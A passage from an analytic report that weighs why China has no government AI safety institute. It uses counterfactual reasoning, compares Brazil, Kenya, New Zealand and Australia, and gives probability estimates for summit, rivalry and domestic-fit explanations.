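The claim that exclusion stopped China from creating an institute implies that China would have created one if the network had let it in. Lebow's *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) argues that counterfactual arguments differ from factual ones only in degree, because both depend on sound assumptions, clear logic and consistency with the evidence.

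Fearon adopts the philosopher Nelson Goodman's standard of cotenability, which requires that the imagined change be able to coexist with the other facts the argument relies on. His example is a debate about the First World War. Van Evera, who also devised the four tests, argued that war would have been much less likely in 1914 if European leaders had not believed so strongly in the advantage of attacking first. Scott Sagan replied that without offensive plans the great powers might have been unable to protect their allies, which could have led to war by another route. According to Fearon, a critic has to show that the imagined event would have changed something else that mattered, and the fact that it could never have happened is no objection.

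Suppose the network's organisers had invited the Chinese government to the San Francisco meeting in November 2024. If that had required a general improvement in relations between Washington and Beijing, the example would not isolate the effect of the invitation, because better relations would also have changed China's reasons for wanting or avoiding an institute. But Britain invited China to Bletchley during a row over spying, when American export controls were already in force, so an invitation was compatible with bad relations. A guest list is also a small decision, and Fearon expects particular policy decisions to be easier to isolate in this way than large causes such as nationalism.

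China would not have needed an institute to accept an invitation. France, Australia and Kenya all became founding members without an institute. The government could have sent officials from CAICT or the foreign ministry. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin would then have lost their main argument for an institute, so an invitation might even have made the association less likely.

An invitation could also have had the opposite effect by reassuring officials who feared a public rebuff. The association's Chinese name was already in use by September, and officials might have launched it in San Francisco with one of them speaking. Either way, the government seems unlikely to have created a new body with its own testers. Later, when AI agents raised concerns inside China and no foreign invitation was at stake, officials gave the extra work to existing agencies. Exclusion therefore probably affected the date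 and standing of China's counterpart more than whether the government built a testing institute.

According to Fearon, comparing the weight of two causes requires at least two imagined cases. Here the other case would be a China without CAC, CAICT or TC260 that the network still excluded. That China would have governed its internet differently for years, and its AI companies might have developed differently too, so the case fails the standard of cotenability, and real countries with other institutions are a better guide.

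### Brazil, Kenya and New Zealand

Three other countries without a confirmed institute differ from China in ways that make them useful comparisons. Like China, each nominated a member of the expert panel behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so all four governments had some contact with international work on AI risk outside the summits.

| Country | Position between the powers | Signed at Bletchley | In the network |
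|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rival of the United States | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Joined WAICO, but no rival of the United States | Yes | No |
| Kenya | In both the network and WAICO | Yes | Yes |
| New Zealand | Close security partner of Britain and the United States | No | No |

Brazil shows that a country can go without an institute for reasons other than rivalry. Like China, it attended the summits and was not in the network. It was also giving the job of governing AI to an existing regulator. According to *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), a paper from the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB, in December 2025 the president sent Congress the text of a bill for a national AI governance system led by the data protection agency. An institute seems to have been a poor fit for Brazil's domestic arrangements, but the lack of a leading developer of advanced models may be reason enough.

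*An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, by the think tank CEBRI, proposes a technical and advisory body with independent governance. The proposed institute's name pairs safety with opportunities, much as the Chinese association's name pairs safety with development, so the wish to balance the two is not unique to Chinese politics.

Kenya is the closest real parallel to inviting China into the network. It joined in 2024, yet no source reports a Kenyan institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) calls for an institute serving the whole continent that would test locally developed models and build on Kenya's membership. An invitation was not enough to produce a national institute in Kenya. But Kenya has far less money and fewer AI companies than China, so it is a poor guide to how China would have responded.

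New Zealand's case is most useful when compared with Australia's. Both countries are close partners of Britain and the United States. Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, was a founding member of the network and now has an institute, but none of this is true of New Zealand. That fits the idea that summits and membership encourage adoption, although Australia also has about five times as many people, which may help explain the difference. Australia took two years after Bletchley to announce its institute, on 25 November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding, according to hey.paris, a personal blog. If a friendly government with a seat in the network needed that long, fifteen months without a Chinese institute is weak evidence that China is hostile to the model.

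Adding Australia brings the number of cases to five, which leaves one degree of freedom by Fearon's calculation. That is very little to draw conclusions from, and none of the added countries has an AI industry like China's.

Comparing more cases requires agreement on which countries have an institute. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists Brazil, Germany and Israel in a "second wave" of countries where institutes were emerging, while CEBRI was still proposing one for Brazil. Surveys can avoid this problem by examining what safety work countries do rather than whether they have an institute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organisation, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for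 adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

A researcher could compare such scores with summit attendance, network membership and the strength of existing regulators to test all three explanations on more than one country. The scores would need checking first, because the project's leaders and contributors include Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Wei Kai of CAICT, who have a stake in how observers judge China. The writing group also warns against treating the scores as a ranking.

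### If the association counts as an institute

This report treats China as a country without a government institute, but that classification can easily change, as the web page for *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* shows. According to the original summary, other jurisdictions had followed Britain and the United States, but China had not. A note added above it in August 2025 calls the association China's "official" counterpart.

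If the association counts as an institute, China adopted the model fifteen months after Bletchley. That is a month later than India and nine months earlier than Australia, so the delay needs no special explanation. China would no longer be a counterexample to the summit explanation, and the 0.2 in the worked example would look too low. Doubling it to 0.4 gives about 0.42 for the summit explanation, 0.22 for geopolitics and 0.36 for domestic fit.

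If the association is not an institute, the Paris launch is not evidence about adoption, and the only evidence left is the wait, which has now lasted three years. Even with the original estimates for a fifteen-month wait, the probability of the summit explanation falls to 0.15 and that of domestic fit rises to 0.46. The choice of definition can therefore move the summit explanation between 0.15 and 0.42, a bigger change than the one from raising the estimate for the Paris launch from 0.7 to 0.9.

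If China counts as an adopter, rivalry could explain only its absence from the international network, since there would be no failure to adopt. Domestic fit would have to explain why China chose a domestic network rather than a single agency. France and India made similar choices with very different institutions, so that explanation would have to identify something the three countries share.

China would also lose most of its value as a test. Most of the remaining countries without institutes would have no major developer of advanced AI, which could explain nearly all of these cases without reference to summits, rivalry or regulators.
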